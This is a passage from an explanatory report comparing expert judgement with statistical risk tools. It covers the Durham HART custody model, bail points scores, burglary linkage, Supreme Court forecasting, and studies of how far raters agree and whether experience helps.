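Recht's proof also concerns the best rule in hindsight, which may be very different from the rule an agency has. As Grove and Meehl point out, ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups. Durham's 14,882 custody events from 2013 would put about 15 in each group on average, too few for a dependable rate. Designers therefore use weighted sums or decision trees, which estimate each group's rate partly from similar groups and can get some rates wrong. Rates also change over time, but Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. An officer can beat a poor or outdated rule even without private information.

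### Recognising a broken leg

In Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg, the expert has information that is missing from the formula. Grove and Meehl conceded that a few good overrides of this kind could be hidden among many bad ones, as some hypothetical figures show.

Suppose an officer and a formula each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts and disagree on 200 of them, so exactly one is right in each of those 200 cases. In 20 of them, the officer has found a rare fact that the formula omits and that really does matter, and is right 18 times. In the other 180, the officer has only weighed the ordinary facts differently, and is right 72 times.

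| Who decides the 200 disputed cases | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| The officer decides them all | 90 |
| The formula decides them all | 110 |
| The officer decides the 20 broken legs and the formula the rest | 126 |
| The formula decides the 20 broken legs and the officer the rest | 74 |

The officer's overall record is worse than the formula's, but the best arrangement still uses the officer. The last row shows the outcome that Grove and Meehl warned about, in which officers stop acting on rare, decisive facts that the formula omits ("broken legs") but still overrule it on ordinary facts.

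The third row is possible only if officers can tell the 20 cases from the 180. Grove and Meehl's two tests are whether anyone could verify a fact and whether its effect is nearly certain. If a custody officer learns that a suspect is about to begin a long prison sentence, that fact passes both tests, because someone in prison is very unlikely to be arrested in Durham. The national warning markers that HART never received pass only the first. A marker for violence is easy to check, but it changes the chance of a new offence without making the outcome nearly certain.

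The officer also needs to know what the formula already includes. If the score already counts past arrests, an officer who raises a grade because of a suspect's long record is counting the same fact twice. If a useful fact turns up often, adding it to the formula makes more sense than relying on each officer to remember it and weigh it correctly.

Some bail judges do use private information well, but a judge's confidence about a case is poor evidence of this. An agency could test its officers' overrides by recording each one with its reason, then checking the outcomes. If 20 in every 1,000 cases involve a fact that the formula omits and that justifies an override, the agency would probably have to pool many officers' records to learn much.

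### Building a points score

In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) describe "select, regress and round", a way to build a score that an officer can add up mentally.

The designer selects a handful of facts one at a time, each time adding the one that most improves the prediction. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then gives each fact a weight. In this version, the regression includes a penalty that shrinks weak weights, sometimes to zero. The designer then rescales the weights so that the largest is a small whole number, usually 3, and rounds the others. For example, weights of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3 would become 3, 2 and 1 points.

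Jung and colleagues tried this on 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from a large American city. Judges there had to decide whether to release defendants without bail, and the only legally relevant question was whether the defendant would miss a court date. The first version of the score had five facts, including unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer. That could have penalised poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and previous missed court dates:

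| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone with 3 points or fewer. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date scores 3 and goes free, while a 25-year-old with the same history scores 4 and has to post bail. About 20% of the 3-point defendants whom judges had released missed a court date.

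Judges had released 69% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that judges following the simple formula would release 79%, and 13.0% of all defendants would miss a court date. The formula performed almost as well as complex models that used all 64 available facts. Much of the judges' disadvantage came from inconsistency between them, since some released more than 90% of defendants and others only half.

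The 13.0% is partly estimated by a model, because the score would release people whom the judges had not released. The researchers tested how much an unrecorded trait could change the estimate, such as a sympathetic manner that made a defendant more likely to be released and more likely to turn up. A trait that tripled the odds of release, and either tripled the odds of missing court or cut them to a third, typically changed the estimate by about one percentage point. The score may therefore not reduce missed court dates, and the evidence that it would release more people is stronger.

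On 21 other datasets, scores with at most five facts had an average AUC of 0.87. That was about the same as ordinary regression with all the facts, of which there were 20 on average, and below the 0.92 of a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees as HART does. Jung and colleagues also derived a formula for what simplification costs:

AUC of the simple score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ))

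Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. γ is the variance of the error that simplification adds, divided by the variance of the full model's scores among people with the same outcome. It averaged 0.22 across the datasets. At that value, simplification lowers an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.88, and an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.73.

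The formula relies on the full model being good. In one of the 21 datasets, the task was to tell whether White could win a chess endgame, and every method based on adding up points did poorly, with or without rounding. A sum of separate points cannot capture how the value of a rook's position depends on where the kings are.

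## Experts and models tested on the same cases

Police who suspect that one burglar is behind several break-ins often have no DNA or other physical evidence to prove it. They then have to judge from details such as where the buildings are and how the burglar got in, which is called linkage analysis. It is a good test of expertise because the question of whether two burglaries share an offender has a definite answer, and researchers can give officers and a formula the same case file.

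### Linking burglaries

Bennell, Bloomfield and colleagues (2010), in *Linkage analysis in cases of serial burglary*, asked 40 Canadian university students and 31 police professionals to assess 38 pairs of commercial burglaries from a large UK city. In eight of the pairs, the same offender had committed both burglaries. For each pair, participants saw a map, the distance between the two buildings, the method of entry, the type of building and the property stolen. They rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that the burglaries had the same offender. They all knew that about 20% of the pairs did.

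About half of each group were also told, in a single sentence of training, that according to previous research, the closer together two burglaries are, the more likely the same person committed both.

The model used distance and nothing else. Bennell and Canter had built it for a 2002 study, using other burglaries from the same database:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.82 − 0.88 × distance in kilometres

Here p is the probability that the same offender committed both burglaries. It is 5.6% for two burglaries at the same spot, 2.4% for two that are 1 km apart and 1.0% at 2 km. These probabilities are much too low for a set in which eight of the 38 pairs were linked, presumably because linked pairs were far rarer in the data used to build the model. But the study compared AUCs, which depend only on how the pairs are ranked. Any formula that ranked closer pairs higher would have had the same AUC, as would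 a person who measured the distances and ranked the pairs that way.

| Who judged the pairs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Untrained police professionals | 0.64 |
| Trained police professionals | 0.71 |
| Untrained students | 0.70 |
| Trained students | 0.79 |
| Distance model | 0.87 |

Participants had all of the model's information but performed worse than the model. On average, they said they relied most on distance, but they also gave a lot of weight to the method of entry, the type of building and the stolen property, which earlier research had found to be fairly poor guides. Students reported relying somewhat more on the map and the distance than professionals did. Much of the experts' disadvantage seems to have come from giving weight to the wrong facts, as in Goldberg's study of psychologists.

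Anyone who had followed the training and ranked the pairs by distance alone would have done as well as the model. Several of the trained professionals rejected this advice. One "discounted distance in the main as burglars are very mobile" and concentrated on the method of entry and what was stolen. Another put the type of building first because of experience with repeat burglars. Research on serial burglars suggests that these beliefs are wrong in most cases, and they were certainly wrong for the burglaries in the test.

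Bennell and colleagues conclude that students gained more from the training because they had no such beliefs to give up. The comments support this better than the scores do, since training raised the students' AUC by 0.09 and the professionals' by 0.07, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some participants judged as many as half of the pairs to be linked, despite knowing the true proportion. In real investigations, this would lead detectives to pursue many false links. It cannot explain the gap in AUC, though, because a person who identifies too many links can still rank the pairs correctly.

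The professionals had some reasonable complaints about the test. They came from the United States, Britain and Canada, and none of them worked in the area where the burglaries took place. A rural Canadian officer may be used to burglars whose targets are about 8 km apart, but the average distance in this set was 2 km. More than half of the professionals also wanted to know when the burglaries had happened, which none of the students mentioned. One asked whether a burglar could rob two places 5 km apart on the same day. The researchers had no dates or times, and police often lack exact times too, because burglars tend to choose empty buildings.

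The sample was a small group of volunteers, recruited mainly through police newsgroups. Of the 51 people who received the booklet, 31 sent it back. Only nine of those who described their jobs were police officers, while 14 were crime analysts and six had related jobs such as police psychologist. The low scores came largely from the nine officers, who were too few for a formal test. The professionals did the task by post with no time limit, which should have helped them.

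Another weakness is the small number of burglaries, which included only eight linked pairs. The paper's 95% range of 0.82 to 0.91 for the model's AUC looks too narrow for so few. A standard formula for that many linked and unlinked pairs puts the lower end at about 0.70. The researchers also could use only burglaries with a known offender. If police find it easier to connect burglaries that are close together, this sample will make distance look more useful than it is.

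An earlier experiment in Finland had results more favourable to the police. In *Expertise and decision-making in the linking of car crime series*, Santtila, Korpela and Häkkänen (2004) gave participants 30 car crimes by ten offenders, three crimes each, and asked them to find the series while thinking aloud. Only 30 of the 435 possible pairs were true links. According to Bennell and colleagues' summary, investigators were significantly more accurate than people with no police background and found about half of the links. But specialists in car crime did no better than novice investigators or experienced investigators from other fields.

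The specialists did concentrate on fewer details of each crime. Participants who linked crimes more accurately tended to use a limited set of details, and to use the timing of the crimes in particular. This supports the complaint about missing dates in the burglary test. The Finnish investigators were also judging crimes from a city much like their own. Police experience may therefore help when the file contains facts that officers know how to use, although further years or specialisation made no measurable difference here. Santtila and colleagues suggested that the details behind successful links could also support automatic linking, but they did not test a formula against the investigators.

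### Custody officers and HART

In Durham, custody sergeants judged real suspects, with access to everything they would normally use. From September 2016 to October 2017, they recorded their own forecasts alongside HART's, and researchers followed the suspects for two years. Thompson reports that HART graded 53.8% of suspects correctly and the officers 52.2%. The results come from a preliminary report by Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who built HART with the force. They became public in January 2022, more than a year after the force had stopped using HART.

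An accuracy of 53.8% is better than chance, because choosing at random among the three grades would be right only a third of the time. The campaign group Fair Trials is therefore wrong to say that it is no better than flipping a coin. Calling everyone moderate is a harder standard to beat, as it would have been right for 48% of the suspects in the 2013 test. Both HART and the officers probably did a little better than that. HART had scored 62.8% in 2013, so the officers were being compared with a model that had lost much of its accuracy, perhaps because its builders had used data from 2008 to 2012.

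HART's clearest advantage was in its low-risk grades, which were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for officers. Since the two were so close in overall accuracy, officers must have done better on the other grades. In the first 888 cases, officers graded 30% of suspects as low risk and HART 28%. If those proportions held for the whole study, the officers' other grades were right about 46% of the time and HART's about 44%. HART was designed to give too many high grades, which would explain this difference. Overall accuracy counts the extra high grades as ordinary mistakes, so it understates how well HART did what Durham wanted.

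Two other published figures are hard to believe as reported. Thompson reports that, of the suspects later brought back for a serious offence, HART had graded 89.8% as high risk and officers 81.2%. Walker (2022), in *AI can predict reoffending, university study finds*, gives the same figures in nearly the same words, so both articles probably drew on one statement. But officers graded only 6.4% of the first 888 suspects as high risk. If about 12% of suspects went on to commit a serious offence, as in 2013, officers could have identified little more than half of them, even if every high-risk grade was correct. The figures would make more sense as the share of serious offenders graded moderate or high, which was 94% for HART in the 2013 test.

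The officers' grades and HART's differed most on which suspects were high risk. In Urwin's figures for the 888 cases, HART graded 134 suspects as high risk and officers graded 57, but only 14 were in both groups. HART graded 12 of the officers' 57 as low risk. Urwin suggests that officers avoided both ends of the scale because mistakes there are the most serious, since a wrong high grade can harm the suspect and a wrong low grade can harm a future victim.

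HART and the officers were equally accurate when they agreed, so HART's whole lead must come from the cases where they disagreed. If they disagreed on about 44% of suspects throughout the study, as in the first 888 cases, HART was right in only about four more of every 100 disputed cases than the officers were. The officers may have been right in some of these cases because they knew of a "broken leg", a fact decisive enough to justify ignoring the model, but the published results do not separate such cases from lucky guesses. Barnes concluded that human judgement was "clearly worth listening to" and that HART had done noticeably better. Thompson gives no margin of error, so the overall lead of 1.6 percentage points could be due to chance.

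The forecasts could also have affected the outcomes. If Checkpoint stopped a suspect graded moderate from offending, the grade would have counted as a mistake. Police grades in domestic abuse cases raise the same problem, because a high grade can lead to protection for the victim.

### The Supreme Court's 2002 term

The best-known contest of this kind involved lawyers. In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) set out to forecast every case the US Supreme Court would hear in the term beginning in October 2002. They predicted whether the Court would affirm (uphold) or reverse the lower court's decision in each case, and how each of the nine justices would vote.

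The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Thirty-eight had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each forecast one or more cases in their own field before oral argument and could use any information they liked. Experts on the same case did not discuss it with one another.

The model consisted of decision trees, in which the answer to each question about a case determines the next question, until a branch ends in a forecast. The researchers had built the trees from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. The trees used six facts:

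- which regional court the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of party bringing the appeal, such as an employer or the federal government
- the type of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative
- whether the party appealing argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

Two trees first predicted whether the decision would be unanimous. If they predicted it would not be, nine more trees each forecast one justice's vote, and some of these used the forecast votes of other justices as inputs.

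| | Model | Experts, each forecast counted | Majority of experts on each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes correct | 75.0% | 59.1% | 58.8% to 65.6% |
| Individual votes correct | 66.7% | 67.9% | not reported |

The last column gives a range because two experts made opposite forecasts in seven cases, which can be counted in different ways. The model's lead on outcomes is statistically significant when every forecast counts separately, but not when the experts on each case count as one. The second method is more appropriate because forecasts of the same case are not independent. With only 68 cases, the lead could have been partly luck. The Court overturns most of the decisions it agrees to review, so someone who always forecast a reversal would be right much more than half the time, and 50% is too low a standard for either the experts or the model.

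The experts were slightly better than the model at forecasting votes but much worse at forecasting outcomes, because their mistakes mattered more in close cases. A mistake about one justice in the majority can reverse the forecast outcome when the Court splits five to four, but not when it splits eight to one. The experts did best on the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst on those in the centre, above all Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided close cases. The model forecast her votes correctly in 70% of cases, according to the National Institute of Justice.

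The experts were also wrong to dismiss some of the facts the model used. When surveyed after their forecasts, large majorities rated the regional court and the types of party on each side as unimportant. They gave great weight to earlier Supreme Court rulings, which the model did not use. Martin and colleagues point out that lawyers learn to concentrate on a few leading cases, whereas the model weighted all 628 past cases equally.

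Different cases can match on all six facts the model uses. In the same term, the Court considered two challenges to the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, one over its law school and one over its undergraduate programme. These two did match, so the model forecast that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She did so in the undergraduate case but voted to uphold the law school's policy.

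The experts did better than the model in the eight cases about judicial power, most of which concerned narrow points of procedure. In one, about whether a worker's lawsuit could move from state to federal court, all three experts correctly forecast that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal. The experts seem to have used details of the statute that the model did not include, and this is the best evidence in the study that legal knowledge helps. But eight cases are very few, and the researchers divided the cases into several areas of law, so a lead in one area could easily arise by chance.

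The model made an especially conspicuous mistake in *Lawrence v. Texas*, forecasting that the Court would uphold a Texas law against gay sex. Two of the three experts correctly forecast a six-to-three reversal. Linda Greenhouse (2004), in *Press Room Predictions*, wrote that the error made her question whether the modelling was worth the effort. One error is weak evidence against a method that was right more often overall, though it would matter a lot to a client who had relied on that forecast.

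A programming error also somewhat weakens the study as a test of forecasts published in advance. The trees were sound, but the code that produced forecasts from them was faulty, so some of the forecasts that the researchers first posted online differed from what the trees implied. The 75% refers to the corrected forecasts.

A later model reduces the worry that statistical methods did well in 2002 only by luck. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) tests a random forest on 28,000 case outcomes and more than 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision. The model beat simple baseline forecasts for both. But no experts took part, so the evidence that a model can beat lawyers at this task still comes mainly from the 68 cases.

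### What the tests leave out

In all these studies, someone had already turned events into cases with recorded facts, for example by deciding whether a lower court's ruling counted as liberal or how to describe the building a burglar had chosen. Martin and colleagues dropped three of the Court's 76 argued cases because they could not decide how to code them. A custody officer can't drop a suspect who is hard to classify, and judgement may be most useful in such cases.

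The burglary test also left out the search for pairs worth comparing. A force with 1,000 unsolved burglaries has 499,500 possible pairs, far more than any analyst could read. A computer can rank them all by distance in moments, so the test probably understates the practical value of a formula. An analyst could then check dates or physical evidence, which the formula does not use, for the top-ranked pairs.

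A forecast is also only part of most officers' work. Custody officers must consider the evidence against the suspect and the public interest before they decide, and Durham's study scored neither. Lawyers often care as much about the legal principle the Court announces as about who wins. Martin and colleagues could not score the experts' views on the legal principle, because the model produced only "affirm" or "reverse". They thought a model could in theory forecast legal principles too, if someone found a reliable way to code the arguments in past cases.

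Finally, professionals can usually look for more information when a file lacks detail. The participants who wanted to know the dates of the burglaries could only complain on a form, whereas an analyst at work could have telephoned the local police. A test with a fixed set of facts doesn't measure whether someone knows what to ask. But Durham's officers were free to ask questions, with the suspect in the building, and they were still no more accurate overall than HART.

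## Agreement between experts and the effect of experience

Durham's results pool the forecasts of many custody officers, so they don't show how much a suspect's grade depended on who was on duty. If officers differ a lot, the same suspect could get a different grade on a different shift. Agencies often rely on experience to narrow these differences. Most research on whether it does comes from outside policing, in studies of people who mark language tests, review grant applications or diagnose patients.

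### How officers can differ

Suppose three officers score the same three suspects for risk, from 0 to 10:

| Officer | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A and B differ only in severity. B gives everyone two points more, but both put the suspects in the same order. A and C are equally severe on average but respond to particular suspects in opposite ways, perhaps because A worries most about past arrests and C about drug use. If A gave Suspect 1 a 3 on Monday and a 5 on Friday, with nothing new in the file, that would be variation within one officer over time. In their book on noise, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call these level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. A score then has four parts:

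score = case's average + officer's severity + officer's response to this case + variation on the day

An agency could correct B by taking two points off every score, but no such adjustment would bring C into line with A.

The simplest way to study agreement is to send the same files to many officers. This shows differences in severity, but if each officer scores each file only once, an officer's consistent reaction to a particular file can't be separated from variation in that officer's scoring from one occasion to another. Separating the two requires officers to score the same files again, after enough time to forget their first answers.

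In real caseloads, each officer sees only some of the cases. If officers score some of the same cases, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate how severely each officer scores and how risky each case is. Without this overlap, an officer's high scores could reflect either severe scoring or an unusually risky set of suspects.

The Varieties of Democracy project uses a model of this kind. Its more than 4,200 country experts rate matters such as how far a government harasses journalists (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*). *What Makes Experts Reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2018) explains that the model assumes each expert perceives a country's true level with some random error, then uses personal cut-offs to turn that impression into a category. An expert with unusually strict cut-offs still counts as reliable if their ratings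 rise and fall with everyone else's. Reliability is 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the expert's random error. The model has no separate term for an expert's stable response to particular cases, so it cannot distinguish an expert with a consistent but unusual view of a country from a careless one.

### Probation and prison staff

Few evaluations of risk tools include a check of whether staff agree on the scores. The Bureau of Justice Assistance cites a review by Desmarais and Singh in which fewer than 4% did.

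*Reevaluating inter-rater reliability in offender risk assessment* (Van der Knaap, Leenarts and colleagues, 2012) reports one of the more realistic checks, in which 38 Dutch probation officers were paired and both members of each pair assessed the same offenders, 75 in all, without discussing them. The tool had 61 scored items and took four to five hours to complete, including an interview. Agreement on whether an offender's risk of reconviction was low, medium or high was at least 0.61 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. It was at least 0.41 for needs such as housing, money and education, but only between 0.21 and 0.40 on many of the items about thinking and attitudes. The two interviews were a month apart on average, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the offenders' lives.

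Morton's 2009 study of OASys, the British tool on which the Dutch one was modelled, avoided that problem by using film. She sent each of 178 staff one of three filmed interviews in which actors played the offenders, so about 60 people scored each case from identical answers. But the staff could not ask their own questions, and interviewing style can affect what an officer learns, as it can when police question victims of domestic abuse. Van der Knaap and colleagues found similar or better agreement among the Dutch officers, even though differences in interviewing style could have lowered it.

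Tools that rely on recorded facts tend to produce more agreement. The Bureau of Justice Assistance contrasts correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 for Minnesota's prison tool with 0.65 in a study of the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a widely used tool with more items that staff must interpret. Wakeling, Mann and Miller (2011), in *Interrater Reliability of Risk Matrix 2000/s*, also found good agreement between a field rater and an independent one on more than 100 sexual offenders. Duwe and Rocque, who studied the Minnesota tool, would call any correlation below 0.75 poor because agreement that low reduces accuracy.

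US federal probation officers agreed much more after they learned to use the 18-point score described earlier, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. In *Training to See Risk*, Oleson, VanBenschoten and colleagues showed more than 1,000 officers a 24-minute film of an interview with a man in his fifties who had a long history of methamphetamine addiction and firearms charges. He now had a job, a stable home and a plan for avoiding relapse. The officers also received his court and prison paperwork. Using their own judgement, 2% graded him low risk, 30% low/moderate, just over 50% moderate and 17% high. The next day, after training and practice with the tool, they watched the film again and used the tool to score him. 91% now graded him low/moderate and nobody graded him high.

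Two officers picked at random would have given the man the same grade about 38% of the time on the first day and about 83% on the second. The first figure is low for people who had attended the same national academy and worked under the same national policies. But the organisers had not defined the four grades, so officers who agreed about the man's chances of reoffending could still have chosen different grades. By the second round, the officers had the tool, the training and a second viewing, so the rise in agreement may not be due to the tool alone. Oleson and colleagues counted low/moderate as correct because that is the grade the tool gives. The 91% therefore measures how well officers followed the scoring rules, and the study provides no evidence on how well they predicted reoffending.

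### Averaging several judgements

Another way to get consistent results is to average several people's judgements of each case. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Better Together* with the form that US intelligence agencies use to check the quality of their analysts' reports. Fifteen raters trained for two hours, discussing sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the form, and then scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

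A single rater's scores were still unreliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.37. The average of two raters reached 0.50, of three 0.61 and of all fifteen 0.90. A standard formula gives nearly the same results:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one. With r at 0.37, the formula gives a reliability of 0.64 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. Averaging works because one rater's severity or odd reaction to a report tends to cancel out another's. It does not remove mistakes that all the raters share, and raters who confer before rating are more likely to share them.

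Dropping one of the form's eight criteria raised reliability about as much as doubling the number of raters. When Marcoci and colleagues removed the criterion on the use of charts and other visual material, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76. Six raters using the full form reached 0.77, but each extra rater has to be paid to read every report. Raters also complained that reports earned credit for features such as headings, whether or not the reasoning under them was any good. Averaging more raters would make such scores more consistent without making them a better measure of reasoning.

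The raters were humanities postgraduates experienced in marking essays, and none had used the form before. Senior intelligence staff might agree with each other more, though real reports would be harder to judge.

### Experience and agreement with others

Experience could lead officers to agree more with their colleagues, to be more consistent in their own judgements or to be more accurate. One of these can happen without the others. Officer C in the example could learn to give the same scores every time and still rank the suspects in the opposite order from Officer A.

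Experience improves agreement most clearly when experts are compared with complete beginners. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) asked ten published writers and 106 college students to rate the creativity of 203 very short stories, without giving them criteria or training. The average of the ten writers' ratings had a reliability of 0.92, and matching that took all 106 students. The average of ten students' ratings would have had a reliability of only 0.53. Applying the averaging formula in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.55 for one writer and about 0.10 for one student.

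The writers' average ratings correlated at 0.71 with the students', so the two groups partly agreed about which stories were creative. The correlation was only 0.22 in an earlier study of poems, and Kaufman and colleagues suggest this may be because fewer students read poetry. Researchers who use this method treat the experts' shared opinion as the best available measure of creativity, because no later event can show which group was right.

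Clinical experience seemed to improve agreement among 44 newly trained raters in *Reliability of assessment of medical students' non-technical skills* (Kerins, Smith and colleagues, 2020). The raters watched videos of students handling simulated cases and scored skills other than medical technique. The reliability of a single rating was 0.37 for raters with more than ten years' clinical experience, but 0.09 both for those with five to ten years and for those with less than five. The two less experienced groups had the same reliability, which suggests that agreement does not improve steadily with experience, though all three figures are very uncertain because the raters scored only three videos. Even among the most experienced raters, a single rating was too unreliable to determine a student's result.

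*Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?*, by Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues, analysed more than 52,000 research grant proposals to the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme from 2014 to 2018. Usually three reviewers scored each proposal independently before discussing it. The researchers measured how far each reviewer's score was from the proposal's average score. In the largest scheme, which funds individual fellowships, the typical gap was 7.4 points out of 100. This understates the disagreement because the average includes the reviewer's own score. With three reviewers, a score 7.4 points from the overall average is about 11 points from the average of the other two.

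Reviewers who had assessed proposals for the same scheme in earlier years disagreed less with their colleagues, but the effect was small. In the fellowship scheme, having assessed 50 earlier proposals was associated with a reduction of about 0.85 points in the 7.4-point gap. Earlier experience with the programme's other schemes made no significant difference. This suggests that reviewers were learning how people score in one setting, which helps consistency, rather than gaining a general skill in judging research. Some of the apparent learning could also come from officials not inviting back reviewers whose scores were far out of line.

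The number of proposals a reviewer read in the same round mattered more. In the fellowship scheme, disagreement rose slightly over the first seven or so proposals and then fell. It was about 15% lower for reviewers with 28 proposals than for those with 18. Seeber and colleagues think a larger batch gives reviewers more cases to compare. An officer who sees suspects one at a time over several weeks has less chance to make such comparisons.

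Other studies found little or no benefit from further experience. In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis followed 20 experienced English teachers as they learned to score recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test. They scored 100 answers before training and 100 more in each of three sessions after training. Training brought their scores closer to one another's and to reference scores set in advance. The later sessions added little, though agreement with the reference scores kept improving somewhat. All four sessions took place within about three weeks, so the study could have missed slower learning.

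Marquardt and colleagues found no link between an expert's reliability and how much the expert had rated for the democracy project, measured either by the years of a country's history covered or by the number of questions answered. This held for all six questions they examined. Basic knowledge seemed to matter more. Experts who rated Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic were less reliable on four of the six questions, though the differences were generally small. The project recruits people who already know their countries well, so its data cannot show how much more reliable they are than beginners.

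### Consistency and accuracy

Experience may improve experts' self-consistency more than their agreement with each other. Davis cites studies by Lim and by Weigle in which essay markers became more self-consistent as they gained experience but did not necessarily move closer to other markers. They may have settled into their own standards. The teachers in Davis's study were already about as self-consistent as professional examiners before training, when they had only some scored examples to guide them. However, the scores they gave to successive test takers were slightly correlated, so the order of test takers seems to have affected the results.

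Raters can also become less consistent over time. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, studied 104 raters of spoken Finnish over 45 rating sessions between 2009 and 2019. Raters who skipped sessions were more likely to become inconsistent, perhaps because they had lost touch with how their colleagues were scoring. Raters also became slightly more lenient as they gained experience. If police officers did the same, a suspect's grade would depend a little on how long the officer had been in the job, even if every officer was consistent from week to week.

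The broadest evidence on how experience affects accuracy comes from mental health. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians who had made diagnoses, forecasts and similar judgements. More experienced clinicians were more accurate, but only by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if experience made no difference. A follow-up covering research from 1997 to 2010 found a difference of 0.16 standard deviations.

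Spengler and colleagues describe their result as an increase in accuracy of almost 13%. The figure probably comes from a common way of converting such effects into success rates, which here gives about 47% for the less experienced group and 53% for the more experienced one. The second rate is about 13% higher than the first, a difference of only six percentage points.

Their measure of experience included education as well as years of practice, and many of the studies compared people who all had some training. The gap can be much wider when one group has no experience. In a 1988 study by Lambert and Wertheimer, people with considerable clinical experience were 1.71 standard deviations more accurate than people with none. As with the short stories, early experience seems to matter far more than later experience. But even early experience doesn't always help, since the students in the burglary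 test did better than the police professionals.

Doctors who have been in practice longer may be at risk of providing lower-quality care, according to the medical review *The relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care*. Only 2% of the studies in the review found that doctors with more years in practice did better on every outcome measured. Older doctors also trained when medical knowledge was different, so the pattern does not prove that practice itself made them worse. It is still a reason not to use years of service as a substitute for testing how well someone performs.

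### When practice produces expertise

Experience makes some people very good at what they do. Ruscio (2006) uses Scrabble players as a model for improving clinical judgement. After much study and practice, some players find the best or nearly the best move under time pressure, apparently without effort. The rules and letter values stay the same from game to game, and players soon see what a move has scored and what it has allowed their opponent to do.

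In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau proposed that features of the task explain why experts do well in some fields and badly in others. He listed chess masters, livestock judges, grain inspectors and test pilots among the good performers, and parole officers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. Experts tended to do well when they judged stable things, faced similar problems repeatedly and received feedback, and badly when they judged human behaviour, each case was different and feedback was scarce. These features often occur together, so his comparison cannot show how much each one matters.

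Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar conclusion from opposite starting points. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying people such as fire commanders who made good decisions quickly. They agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The setting must contain regular patterns that connect what the person can observe with what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. The patterns need not be perfect; a poker player, for example, can become skilled despite the luck of the cards.

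Custody officers' forecasts partly meet the first condition. HART's grades distinguished riskier suspects, so the records contain patterns, though fairly weak ones. The second condition is harder to meet, because the officer may have dealt with hundreds of other suspects by the time anyone can check a two-year forecast. Officers are also more likely to hear about suspects who return to custody than about those who stay out of trouble, which could lead them to overestimate how many people reoffend.

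The other jobs have gaps in feedback too. Bail judges never see how the defendants they detain would have behaved on release, and employment caseworkers never see how the jobseekers they help would have done on their own. A child protection screener who dismisses a report may hear about the family again only if something goes wrong.

Sometimes a decision produces the evidence that seems to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands between patients, and so infected them. Similarly, a probation officer who supervises someone closely will probably notice more broken rules than an officer who rarely sees the person, and these can then seem to prove that the high risk grade was right.

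The same officer may have expertise in other parts of the job. An officer who tries to calm an angry detainee finds out within minutes whether it worked, and can try something else next time. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often fail to recognise where their skill ends, and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, which covered 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians, also found only a small link between confidence and accuracy.

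Agencies can improve feedback, most easily for categories that experts define. During training, the teachers in Davis's study saw the reference score right after giving their own. A child protection agency could similarly have screeners classify reports that a panel had already classified, then show them the panel's answer after each one. This would teach screeners to apply the panel's standard, including any mistakes in it.

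Forecasting is harder to learn from experience. An agency could send officers the outcomes of their past cases, but serious offenders are so rare that an officer would need very many cases to learn to recognise them. Even prompt feedback may not be enough when the patterns are weak. After Goldberg's 1965 study, judges trained on separate sets of personality profiles and were told the right answer straight after each one, but none became as accurate as a simple formula.

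## Agency records of police risk grades and probation overrides

Police forces and probation agencies record the grades their officers give, and researchers can match these to later arrests. The records cover real decisions in tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, far more than any experiment. But officers act on their grades, for example by arranging protection for a victim, which may prevent the harm they predicted.

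### The DASH questionnaire

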